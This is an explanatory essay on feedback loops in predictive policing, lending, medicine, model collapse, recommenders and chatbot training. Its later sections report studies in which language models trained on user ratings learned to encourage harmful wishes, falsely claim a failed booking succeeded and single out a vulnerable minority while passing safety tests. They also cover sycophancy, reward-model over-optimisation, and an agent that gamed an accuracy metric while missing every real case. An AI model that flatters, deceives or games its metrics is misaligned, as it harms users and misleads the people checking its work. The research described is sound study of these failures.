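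All of this assumes that officers and residents record crime at its true rate in every area. Ensign and colleagues warn that their solutions might fail if this assumption is false. If residents of one district distrust the police and report fewer burglaries, the missing reports act like the biased watch-time logs in Hardt's model, and correcting for patrol frequency will not restore them. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and co-authors that shows this effect. Two different models predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims rarely went to the police, even though the simulation did not include patrols.

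### Oakland, Los Angeles and Baltimore

The best-known evidence for a policing loop comes from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which applied PredPol's published algorithm to Oakland's police records of drug crime. Lum and Isaac compared the records with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey and a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, while estimated drug use was fairly even. They ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and found that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

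That result shows a model reproducing a bias in its data, which can happen without a feedback loop. Lum and Isaac tested for the loop separately. They assumed that officers would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed the extra incidents back into the algorithm. The predicted crime rate in the targeted places rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. The size of that gap depends on the 20% figure, which Lum and Isaac chose. The Markup (2021) also pointed out that the study did not use PredPol's actual predictions.

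PredPol objected that it does not forecast drug crime. A company representative told Mic, for its article *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that drug enforcement can vary between officers and neighbourhoods. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the research group HRDAG, Lum replied that drug crime was useful for the test because health surveys provide an independent measure of it. She argued that any uncorrected police records could cause the same problem, since reporting also varies between neighbourhoods. This is a good reason to expect some bias in reported crime, but it doesn't show that the bias grows as fast as it would if the data contained only crimes that police discovered themselves.

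There is one randomised trial, and it found no sign of racial bias from the software. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrests from an experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol, each 500 feet square. Either the algorithm or a human analyst, selected at random, had drawn the boxes, and officers did not know which. The share of arrests by ethnic group did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analyst's days.

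Arrests inside the algorithm's boxes were about double those inside the analysts' boxes, but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar for both sets of boxes in two divisions. In the third, they were lower in the algorithm's boxes, at 8.5% compared with 14.9% in the analysts' boxes.

A loop is less likely in the trial than in the Oakland simulation because the trial's forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and used reported crime instead of arrests. Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be warranted if a department switches to using arrest data or to forecasting crimes where officers have discretion over enforcement.

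The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a slow feedback loop. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random in the same neighbourhoods, so any distortion that built up in the crime records could have affected both sets of maps. The analysts were not a neutral baseline either, because they too relied on police information. The trial is good evidence that the algorithm did not immediately make arrests more racially skewed than the analysts did. It does not show whether both methods were skewed, or whether years of use would have changed the result. Brantingham also had a conflict of interest, because he had co-created PredPol. Graduate students at his university complained about this to the city's police commissioners in a letter reported by Courthouse News.

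Ordinary police work can create the same loop without machine learning. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, comparing PredPol with hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places where recent crime was densest. They ran the simulation in eight settings, varying the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents' reports counted. Both approaches concentrated patrols over time. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings, and in five it had the smallest racial gap in police presence.

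The group concludes that PredPol was fairer in the short run but that its bias grew faster. The second finding depends on what PredPol is compared with, because hot-spot policing based on only the last month of crime had the fastest-growing gap in police presence in five settings. In some runs the extra patrols went to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result. These simulations give little reason to expect that replacing the software with a map of recent crimes would end the feedback loop.

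### What police forces did with the tools

Los Angeles abandoned its predictive policing systems without establishing whether they distorted the data they learned from. In March 2019 the police department's inspector general reported that the department's data were too poor to show how particular programmes affected crime, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*. Such data are also unlikely to show whether a programme distorts its own inputs.

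The next month the department ended Operation LASER, which mapped places linked to gun and gang violence. The Los Angeles Times reported in *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019) that the decision followed concerns about unfair targeting of Black and Latino communities. The department dropped PredPol in April 2020. The police chief blamed the cost of the pandemic, but a campaigner told BuzzFeed News that public pressure was the real reason.

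In England, Avon and Somerset Police built dozens of predictive models, many of which scored people instead of places. According to *Predictive policing*, a page by the campaign group Liberty, two models that Bristol City Council used to assess the risk of child exploitation were shut down after staff called them "not fit for operational use". Avon and Somerset Police say they monitor deployed models and switch them off when appropriate. These closures show that institutions can withdraw a faulty system, but not that anyone had found and corrected a feedback loop.

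Police interest in AI has broadened. The British government's national centre for police AI has £75 million over three years, and the Home Office's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* lists digital evidence, deepfakes and retail crime among its first priorities. In the United States, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed a September 2026 report by 404 Media that Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity and pass leads to local police, who stop drivers. If the results of those stops were used in later analyses, they would also be selective labels, because the police would have no results for the drivers they did not stop.

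### Loans never made and treatments withheld

The gap in lending data is simpler, since lenders see repayment only on the loans they make. Ensign and colleagues name loans and hiring as decisions with this kind of selective feedback, though they model only policing. Suppose a lender accepts applicants whose predicted chance of default is below 10%, and two groups both have a true default rate of 8%. If the model predicts 5% for one group, the lender makes the loans, sees more defaults than it expected and raises the estimate. If the model predicts 14% for the other group, the estimate stays at 14% because the lender makes no loans to that group and gets no repayment data to correct it.

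The lender therefore corrects its model where it is too optimistic about applicants, but may never correct it where it is too pessimistic. Its usual performance checks will miss the pessimism because they cover only the loans it made. Retraining on more repaid loans could even make its managers more confident in the model. Some refused applicants will borrow elsewhere, and credit bureau records of those loans could supply part of the missing evidence, much as residents' reports do in the urn. But people who find another lender may differ from those who don't, and if their loans have worse terms, they will be harder to repay.

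Even when a hospital records every outcome, medical predictions can cause a different problem by changing those outcomes. Suppose a hospital gives a demanding treatment to 100 patients with a mild form of an illness and 100 with a severe form. Eighty of the mild cases and 40 of the severe ones survive. A model trained on these records correctly predicts a 40% chance of survival for severe cases, and doctors stop treating anyone whose predicted chance is below 50%, to spare them the burden. In the next group of 200 patients, only 10 of the severe cases survive.

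Thirty more people have died, yet the model appears to have improved. If we take its scores to predict that mild cases will live and severe cases will die, it was right about 140 patients before the change (80 survivors and 60 deaths) and 170 afterwards (80 survivors and 90 deaths). Retraining lowers the predicted survival of severe cases to 10%, which seems to justify withholding treatment. The original error was to judge whether treatment was worthwhile by how likely treated patients were to survive, when the hospital needed to know how much treatment improved their chances.

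*When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) proves that this can happen even when a model still separates high-risk from low-risk patients accurately after deployment. Checking calibration, meaning whether 40% of patients given a 40% chance of survival actually survive, would catch the change in this example until the hospital retrained the model. The paper also shows that a model with good calibration both before and after deployment can't have helped doctors make better decisions, because it left the pattern of outcomes unchanged. These are mathematical results, so they establish that the harm is possible but don't measure how many hospitals it has affected.

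Whether the loop is balancing or reinforcing depends on what doctors do with a bad prognosis. It is balancing if they give patients with a high predicted risk extra care, as in the school districts that help students at risk of not graduating, and reinforcing if they give those patients less. The same model, with the same accuracy, could therefore create a balancing loop in one hospital and a reinforcing loop in another that has different treatment rules.

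### Models trained on model-written text

Language models learn from large collections of text, which increasingly include text written by earlier models. This loop could make rare material disappear. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of human writing, and a simple model learns word frequencies from a sample of 1,000 words. The sample has a 37% chance of missing the word. If it does, the model gives the word a probability of zero, and a successor trained only on that model's output can never recover it.

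Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, showed that real language models can degrade in a similar way when each generation learns from the output of the one before. The models first lost the rare parts of the original distribution and later produced much worse text. They called this model collapse. The damage was minor when they kept 10% of the original data in every round.

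*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) objects that developers normally keep their old data. It compares replacing the training set in every round with adding new synthetic text to the existing real text. Replacement made the models progressively worse, but accumulation kept the error within a limit. In the example of the rare word, accumulation helps because the original sentences that contain it remain in the training set, so every new model is trained on them again.

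Hardt extended the theory in 2026 by treating human text as a stable signal. If a fraction *λ* of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh human text, retraining multiplies the model's distance from the human distribution by *λ* each round, just as *β* did for watch time. The model still approaches the human distribution if the human share shrinks towards zero, provided that the shares add up to infinity over all rounds. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would be enough, but 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on would not.

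As with the overrated video, keeping all the old data slows this correction. Hardt shows that when each round adds fixed amounts of human and generated text to a growing pool, the distance after *t* rounds is roughly proportional to *t<sup>−h</sup>*, where *h* is the human share of each addition. Ten times as many rounds reduce the distance by only about a fifth if that share is 10%, and by about two thirds if it is 50%.

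The two replies cover different sources of error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied the new errors that arise when each model learns from a limited sample. Hardt assumes unlimited data, and under his assumptions, training a model only on its own output leaves it unchanged. His theory therefore explains how human text removes an inherited error, but it can't show how much human text a real system needs to offset sampling errors.

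Together, the results suggest that collapse is probably not inevitable for developers who keep their human text and continue adding to it. This is harder to do if they can't tell which new text people wrote. If a team labels 20% of each new training set as human text, but a model wrote half of that portion, the true human share is 10%. In Hardt's version without a growing pool, the team would then need 22 rounds instead of 11 to remove nine tenths of an error.

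## Users who adapt to a system and reward its faults

A lender can miss faults in its system because it has no repayment data on the people it turns away. A company with plenty of user data can also miss a fault, because its system has affected who its users are or what they approve of.

Suppose a chatbot flatters people who ask it for advice. Some users may come to believe the flattery and stop seeing it as a fault. Others may find it annoying and leave, so the company hears mainly from people who don't mind. Users may also trust the chatbot more because it agrees with them, and start asking for answers that serve them badly. Each of these changes can raise the chatbot's ratings without improving its advice.

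The result of an A/B test can reverse just because some users have left. Suppose 1,000 people use the chatbot, half of them enjoy flattery, and the company compares the flattering version with a candid one.

| Users | Approve of the flattering version | Approve of the candid version |
|---|---|---|
| 500 who enjoy flattery | 90% | 60% |
| 500 who dislike it | 40% | 80% |
| All 1,000 | 65% | 70% |
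| The 700 left after 300 who dislike it leave | 76% | 66% |

If a company tests a candid version of its system against a flattering one among all 1,000 users, the candid version wins. But if the company has already launched the flattering version and 300 of the people who dislike it have left, the flattering version wins the same test by ten points, although nobody has changed their mind. This is a stabilised failure, because the flattery drove away the people whose ratings would have counted against it. A survey of former users could reveal the problem, which ratings miss because they come only from current users.

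### How a system can gain by changing its users

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes in a system's input data that the system itself causes. A news site's articles can change who visits, for example when inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. They can also change what existing visitors like. People who have seen a false story tend to find it more believable afterwards, which may make them more interested in similar stories. Such shifts can be desirable, as when a collision alert prevents the crash it predicted by making drivers brake.

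A recommender can therefore improve its score by making people easier to predict, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. Krueger and colleagues studied when training would lead a system to do this. A program that learns only from the accuracy of its next prediction gets no reward for making next month's clicks more predictable. The group describes the incentive as present but hidden from the program, and a different training method can reveal it.

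The researchers tested this with a simple game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but loses a full point in the next. A program that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −½. Cooperation here stands for changing the environment now to make later rounds easier, so the researchers wanted a program trained only on its immediate reward to defect, and it did when they used a standard training method.

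The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate scored well over time, so this selection often spread cooperation through the population, although nobody had changed the reward. A company that uses long A/B tests to choose between versions of a recommender could cause the same effect by accident. A version might win because its earlier recommendations had made users easier to please.

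The group also simulated a news site, assuming that showing users an article on a topic made them more interested in it and that types of user who disliked the top article visited less often. The audience typically narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also sped up the narrowing and changed users' interests more. The extra change in interests appeared only in programs that were more than 60% accurate.

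The researchers tried rotating the programs between separate copies of the environment, so that if one program changed its users, another would get the benefit. This nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in the game but did not work well on the simulated news site.

### Training a chatbot on approval

Chatbot companies can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users for free, so the ratings are an attractive reward signal. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what training on such ratings could do. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the latest version of the model talked to simulated users, who rated its replies, and the researchers then trained it to produce more replies like the approved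 ones and fewer like the rejected ones.

Other language models played the users. The researchers wrote the scenarios so that harmful replies could earn approval, and covered four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
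| Advice on a risky act | Advice that led to an enjoyable experience | Leave out the risks and nudge the user towards the act |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Similar training also made Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters behave harmfully.

Williams and colleagues reran the therapy conversations with a mix of users, because it may seem unrealistic that every user would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use. Most users gave sensible feedback, but a minority approved of harmful encouragement. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the main version, the descriptions implied that the minority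 were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the result held without that hint.

Ordinary checks could easily miss a fault that affects so few people. Suppose the vulnerable 2% of users approve of 20% of good replies and 90% of harmful ones. If the model switches to harmful replies for them alone, overall approval rises by 1.4 percentage points, which a product team would probably welcome. An auditor who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none that involve a vulnerable user. In the experiment, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice).

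As one of two main remedies, the researchers mixed standard safety-training examples into every round. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the remedy had worked.

The other remedy was to have a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but it fell short. In the therapy and political conversations, GPT-4o-mini caught most of the clearly harmful replies, but the model being trained still learned to be harmful from the borderline ones that passed. In the booking and risky-advice conversations, GPT-4o-mini missed much of the harm. Filtering stopped the booking assistant from falsely claiming success, but the assistant then learned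 to steer people away from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a small group of users who reward bad behaviour. It doesn't show how many real users would reward such behaviour, because the users were simulated and the researchers designed their reactions. The simulated users' standards also didn't change during training.

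### People who prefer the flattering answer

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides evidence from real people. It examines social sycophancy, the paper's term for a model affirming a user's actions or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that she did what was right for her.

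Researchers first gave 11 language models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, a total of 11,587 prompts. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The Decoder describes the case of someone who hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors should take their rubbish home because there were no bins, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

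Some of the prompts were 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked only posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. The human rate was 0% because of this selection, which partly explains the gap, though the researchers report similar results with other human judges. The models also endorsed 47% of statements about deception, illegality and other potentially harmful acts.

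These rates count only replies that clearly affirmed or rejected the action. On the general advice questions, the median was 885 such replies per model out of 3,027, so the rates leave out many replies that did neither. Several of the models, including GPT-4o, are also now old.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person either a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models, or a non-sycophantic one.

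After the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated how right they had been about one point higher on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote messages to the other person, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones.

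In the live chat, people also rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, and were about 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Many called it "objective" or "fair", though it was echoing their own views. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not significantly reduce its influence on their judgement.

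Cheng and colleagues compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one and had no neutral chatbot, because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The difference between the two groups therefore combines any harm from flattery with any benefit from criticism. In the live chats, nobody heard the other side of the conflict, so some of the people who felt more justified may have been right. The study measured what people intended to do after a single conversation, not whether they later apologised or came back to the chatbot.

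Even so, the preference matters for the feedback loop because people showed it after a single conversation, so users would not need months of adapting before their ratings favoured sycophancy. The preference also suggests that, on average, a company might lose more users with candid answers than with flattering ones. Cheng and colleagues think that training on users' immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic, though they did not test this by training a model. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which a later section covers, is a real case to compare with their argument.

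### Beliefs that return as evidence

A loop between users and a language model could also affect what a whole population believes. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that models learn people's beliefs from data and repeat them back, and that people then hold those beliefs more firmly and pass them on to the next model. It predicts that this will eventually lead populations to settle on false beliefs that are hard to change.

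In the group's mathematical model, *N* − 1 people and one AI all estimate the same unknown number. Each person takes a noisy measurement in every round. The AI combines everyone's current estimates and sends back the result, which people combine with their own measurements. Evidence is double-counted because each person treats the AI's estimate as independent, although it already includes her own earlier estimate, and the AI then treats her updated estimate as new evidence.

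The AI gives weight *λ<sub>1</sub>* to each person's estimate, and each person gives weight *λ<sub>2</sub>* to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's estimate as much as one's own. An old estimate travels from the AI to all *N* − 1 people and back, so each round trip multiplies its influence by *(N − 1)λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub>*. If this product is 0.9, the influence falls to about 0.5% of its starting value after 50 round trips, and the group converges on the truth. If the product is 1.1, the influence grows about 117-fold. Early errors then outweigh all the new measurements, and everyone becomes confident in a false number. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group stops converging on the truth when the product exceeds 1.

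With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. This assumes that the weight the AI gives each person doesn't shrink as the group grows. If the AI treated the whole group as equivalent to one person, *λ<sub>1</sub>* would be *1/(N − 1)* and the product would be *λ<sub>2</sub>*, so lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. The paper acknowledges that people tend to trust each individual less as a group grows. It also lists forces that work against lock-in, including fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human data.

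The group also simulated the process in ordinary language. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano each held an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debate forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, they consulted an "authority", played by the same language model, which summarised the opinions of all 100. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. The simulated people received no new outside evidence, and the researchers told them how much to trust the authority. The result shows how lock-in might happen, but real people may not update their opinions as language models do.

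The group looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations between ChatGPT models and 167,000 users over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo.

They then checked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a new model version, reasoning that most other influences change gradually. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches. They also followed the most active 1% of users to check whether the drop came only from different people arriving. All six measures in that analysis pointed to less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and the main measure was not one of them.

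These results are consistent with a feedback loop, but they don't establish one. A loop requires the new version to have learned from earlier users, but a new version can also change what people write because it is better at certain tasks or replies in a different style. A drop in the variety of messages also doesn't show that users' beliefs have narrowed or become less accurate. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't yet certain why the drops occurred and call for randomised experiments, which AI companies are well placed to run.

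### Recommenders and political opinion

Researchers have run such experiments on recommenders, which critics have long accused of making people's political views more extreme. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a site that imitated YouTube. In three of them, people started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. Some people saw recommendations split evenly between the two sides of the issue, while others saw three of the four take the same side as the last video.

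The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals chose about 6 percentage points more liberal videos, and conservatives chose about 12 points fewer. But opinions barely changed, and most effects were indistinguishable from zero. The largest significant effect was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, among moderates in one study who had started with a conservative video. In a fourth experiment, videos that became steadily more extreme changed people's opinions no more than videos that stayed equally extreme.

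This is strong evidence against the claim that a slanted recommender quickly radicalises most of its viewers. The three main experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, and they detected some effects from the opening video. But Liu and colleagues stress that they can't rule out effects from months or years of viewing, or on a small group of susceptible people. If 2% of viewers moved halfway across the scale, the average would change by only 0.01, too little for the experiments to detect reliably.

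Slow effects are hard to rule out because small shifts might accumulate or fade. Suppose each session moves a viewer by 0.001. If the shifts are permanent, 100 sessions add up to 0.1. If a tenth of the accumulated shift fades between sessions, the total never exceeds 0.01. Data from single sessions, averaging 23 minutes, can't show which happens.

A longer experiment did find some effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users of X to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made opinions on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump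 unacceptable. The researchers told PsyPost that these effects were small by conventional standards but had appeared after only seven weeks. The algorithm did not detectably change people's party identification or their hostility towards the other side.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative political activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. Of the people who switched to the algorithm, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. This would be a case of hysteresis, since the algorithm's influence would outlast its use. It could also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from turning the algorithm off.

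No group in the X experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so that the effect persists is inferred from two different sets of people. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which was not the default, and people who choose it may respond differently from those who don't. A conservative shift in opinion is not in itself a failure, but the finding suggests that an experiment that only turns a system off can miss effects the system has already had.

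Experiments that assign individual users to different feeds also share a weakness with the Los Angeles policing trial, because both groups of users can receive the same altered supply of videos and the same retrained model. Liu and colleagues kept the supply of videos largely fixed. To measure these shared effects, researchers would need to compare whole communities or separate versions of a platform over several rounds of retraining.

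## What happens to a metric when a system is optimised for it

Clicks, watch time and approval ratings are subject to Goodhart's law once a company uses them to choose what its system does. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was writing about British monetary policy, but people now apply the law to almost any target.

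*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which the relationship between a metric and a goal can collapse. In each, someone cares about a goal *G* but uses a metric *M* to choose between options.

### Four ways for a metric to fail

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a video site runs A/B tests on many versions of its recommender and launches the one with the largest measured gain in watch time. That version probably had good luck as well as a good design. If the true gains and the measurement errors both follow bell curves centred on zero, the expected true gain is the measured gain times

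*Var(G) / [Var(G) + Var(error)]*

where *Var* is the variance, a measure of spread. With equal variances, a version that measured +1% will on average turn out to add 0.5%. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric. It is also fairly mild, since the version with the best score is still the best bet.

In extremal Goodhart, the metric tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not beyond it. For example, longer chatbot answers may usually be better, so a model trained on people's preferences may score longer answers higher. Optimising a chatbot for that score then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions this happening in experiments with the setup used for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT.

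Causal Goodhart happens when acting on a metric changes its relationship to the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a windmill builder relies on a map of wind speeds, but a large group of windmills slows the wind. Predictive policing has the same problem if a department treats the crimes its officers discover as a measure of crime.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. For example, creators lengthened their videos when YouTube switched to watch time. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of response to an incentive a cobra effect, after a story in which British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

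Noise can do more damage than the bell-curve example suggests if the metric occasionally has huge errors. Suppose 10,000 videos have true quality spread evenly between 0 and 10, and a logging fault adds 100 points to ten of them at random. The 1,000 videos with the highest scores have an average quality of about 9.5. But the top ten are the videos that got the extra points, and their average quality is about 5, no better than a random choice. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that when extreme errors are common enough relative to extreme values of the goal, higher scores can even go with lower quality among the top-scoring options.

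### The over-optimisation curve

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how far developers can optimise a language model for one metric, the score from a reward model, before true quality falls. Developers can't ask a person to judge every answer a chatbot gives in training, so they ask people to pick the better answer in a set of pairs and train a reward model to predict those choices. Training a chatbot to raise this score is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

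Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a language model for a proxy's score and checked the gold score as they went.

The simplest method they used was best-of-*n*, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The gold score followed the curve

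*R = d(α − βd)*

where *R* is the gain over the original model. The distance *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the model would normally write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is *log n − (n − 1)/n*, using the natural logarithm. The coefficient *α* sets how quickly quality rises at first, and *β* sets how quickly further selection erodes the gain.

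The slope of the curve is *α − 2βd*, so quality peaks at *d = α/(2β)* and returns to its starting level at *d = α/β*. The table uses *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Answers to choose from, *n* (approximate) | Distance, *d* | Gain in true quality, *R* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 1.20 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0.80 |
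| 196 billion | 5 | 0 |

Choosing from six answers gives almost two thirds of the possible gain, and the gain falls slowly after its peak. The researchers chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000, where *d* is about 3.2. The last two rows go far beyond the range they tested.

With reinforcement learning, true quality also rose and then fell, following the formula *R = d(α − β log d)*. With both methods, the proxy's score kept climbing after true quality had peaked, so a team that looked only at that score would have no reason to stop optimising.

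Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation led to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart, since their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that the curves might not hold for stronger models.

The setup also treats the gold model's judgement as the truth. If people give high ratings to answers that only look right, the reward model and the people who check it can make the same mistake. Participants in the sycophancy experiments rated the flattering replies as better, which suggests this is a real concern.

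### How well the curve has held up

A similar curve appears when developers train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4 as the judge and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length was not the whole problem.

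More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models, using a 70-billion-parameter judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest true quality that best-of-*n* could reach with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the peak by only about 40%.

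Aouad and colleagues' theory also indicates how hard to optimise. The limit on KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a higher limit risks over-optimisation and a lower one wastes data. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted about as well as the square root of the logarithm. They have yet to test the law with human judges.

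Collecting new preferences during training is another way to delay the fall in true quality. Gao and colleagues calculated that if a team splits the same total distance into *k* rounds and trains a new reward model for each, true quality rises by an amount proportional to *log k*, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. They assumed that the coefficients stay the same in every round.

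*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of RLHF. Over-optimisation shrank as the reward models improved, but the gains began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original language model was the most robust approach, although it left less room for optimisation. The repeated rounds form a balancing loop because each round's answers reveal mistakes that the next reward model can learn to avoid, provided the judges can recognise them.

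### From one bad choice to a lasting fault

A team can reverse over-optimisation by returning to an earlier version if it has some way to see that quality has fallen, so over-optimisation is not necessarily a stabilised failure. Reversing it gets harder when the team uses the same metric to decide which version to launch, which data to keep and which tests to trust.

Suppose a reward model overrates long answers. A team compares two versions of its system and launches the wordier one because it scores higher. The team then trains the next version on the highest-scoring answers, which makes it wordier still. When an engineer proposes a test that penalises padding, it ranks the versions in the opposite order, so the team concludes that the new test is unreliable.

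If the team only reused the flawed reward model every quarter, the wordiness would be a repeated error that a better reward model would end. The failure becomes stabilised when the wordy answers enter the training data, because a new reward model would leave those examples in place. It also becomes stabilised when the high scores of wordy versions increase the team's confidence in the score, because the team may then see no reason to build a new reward model.

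Trust in a metric can also override people's direct impressions. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had launched a ChatGPT update because evaluations and A/B tests looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

A system can score well on a metric while failing at its task. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), by the Clinical Augmented Intelligence (CLAI) group, describes a medical prototype that repeatedly rewrote its own instructions for finding symptoms in patient records. For brain fog after Covid, which affected 3% of patients, the system at one point reached 95% accuracy without detecting a single case. Among 1,000 patients, that would mean missing all 30 real cases and raising 20 false alarms, for only 50 errors in total.

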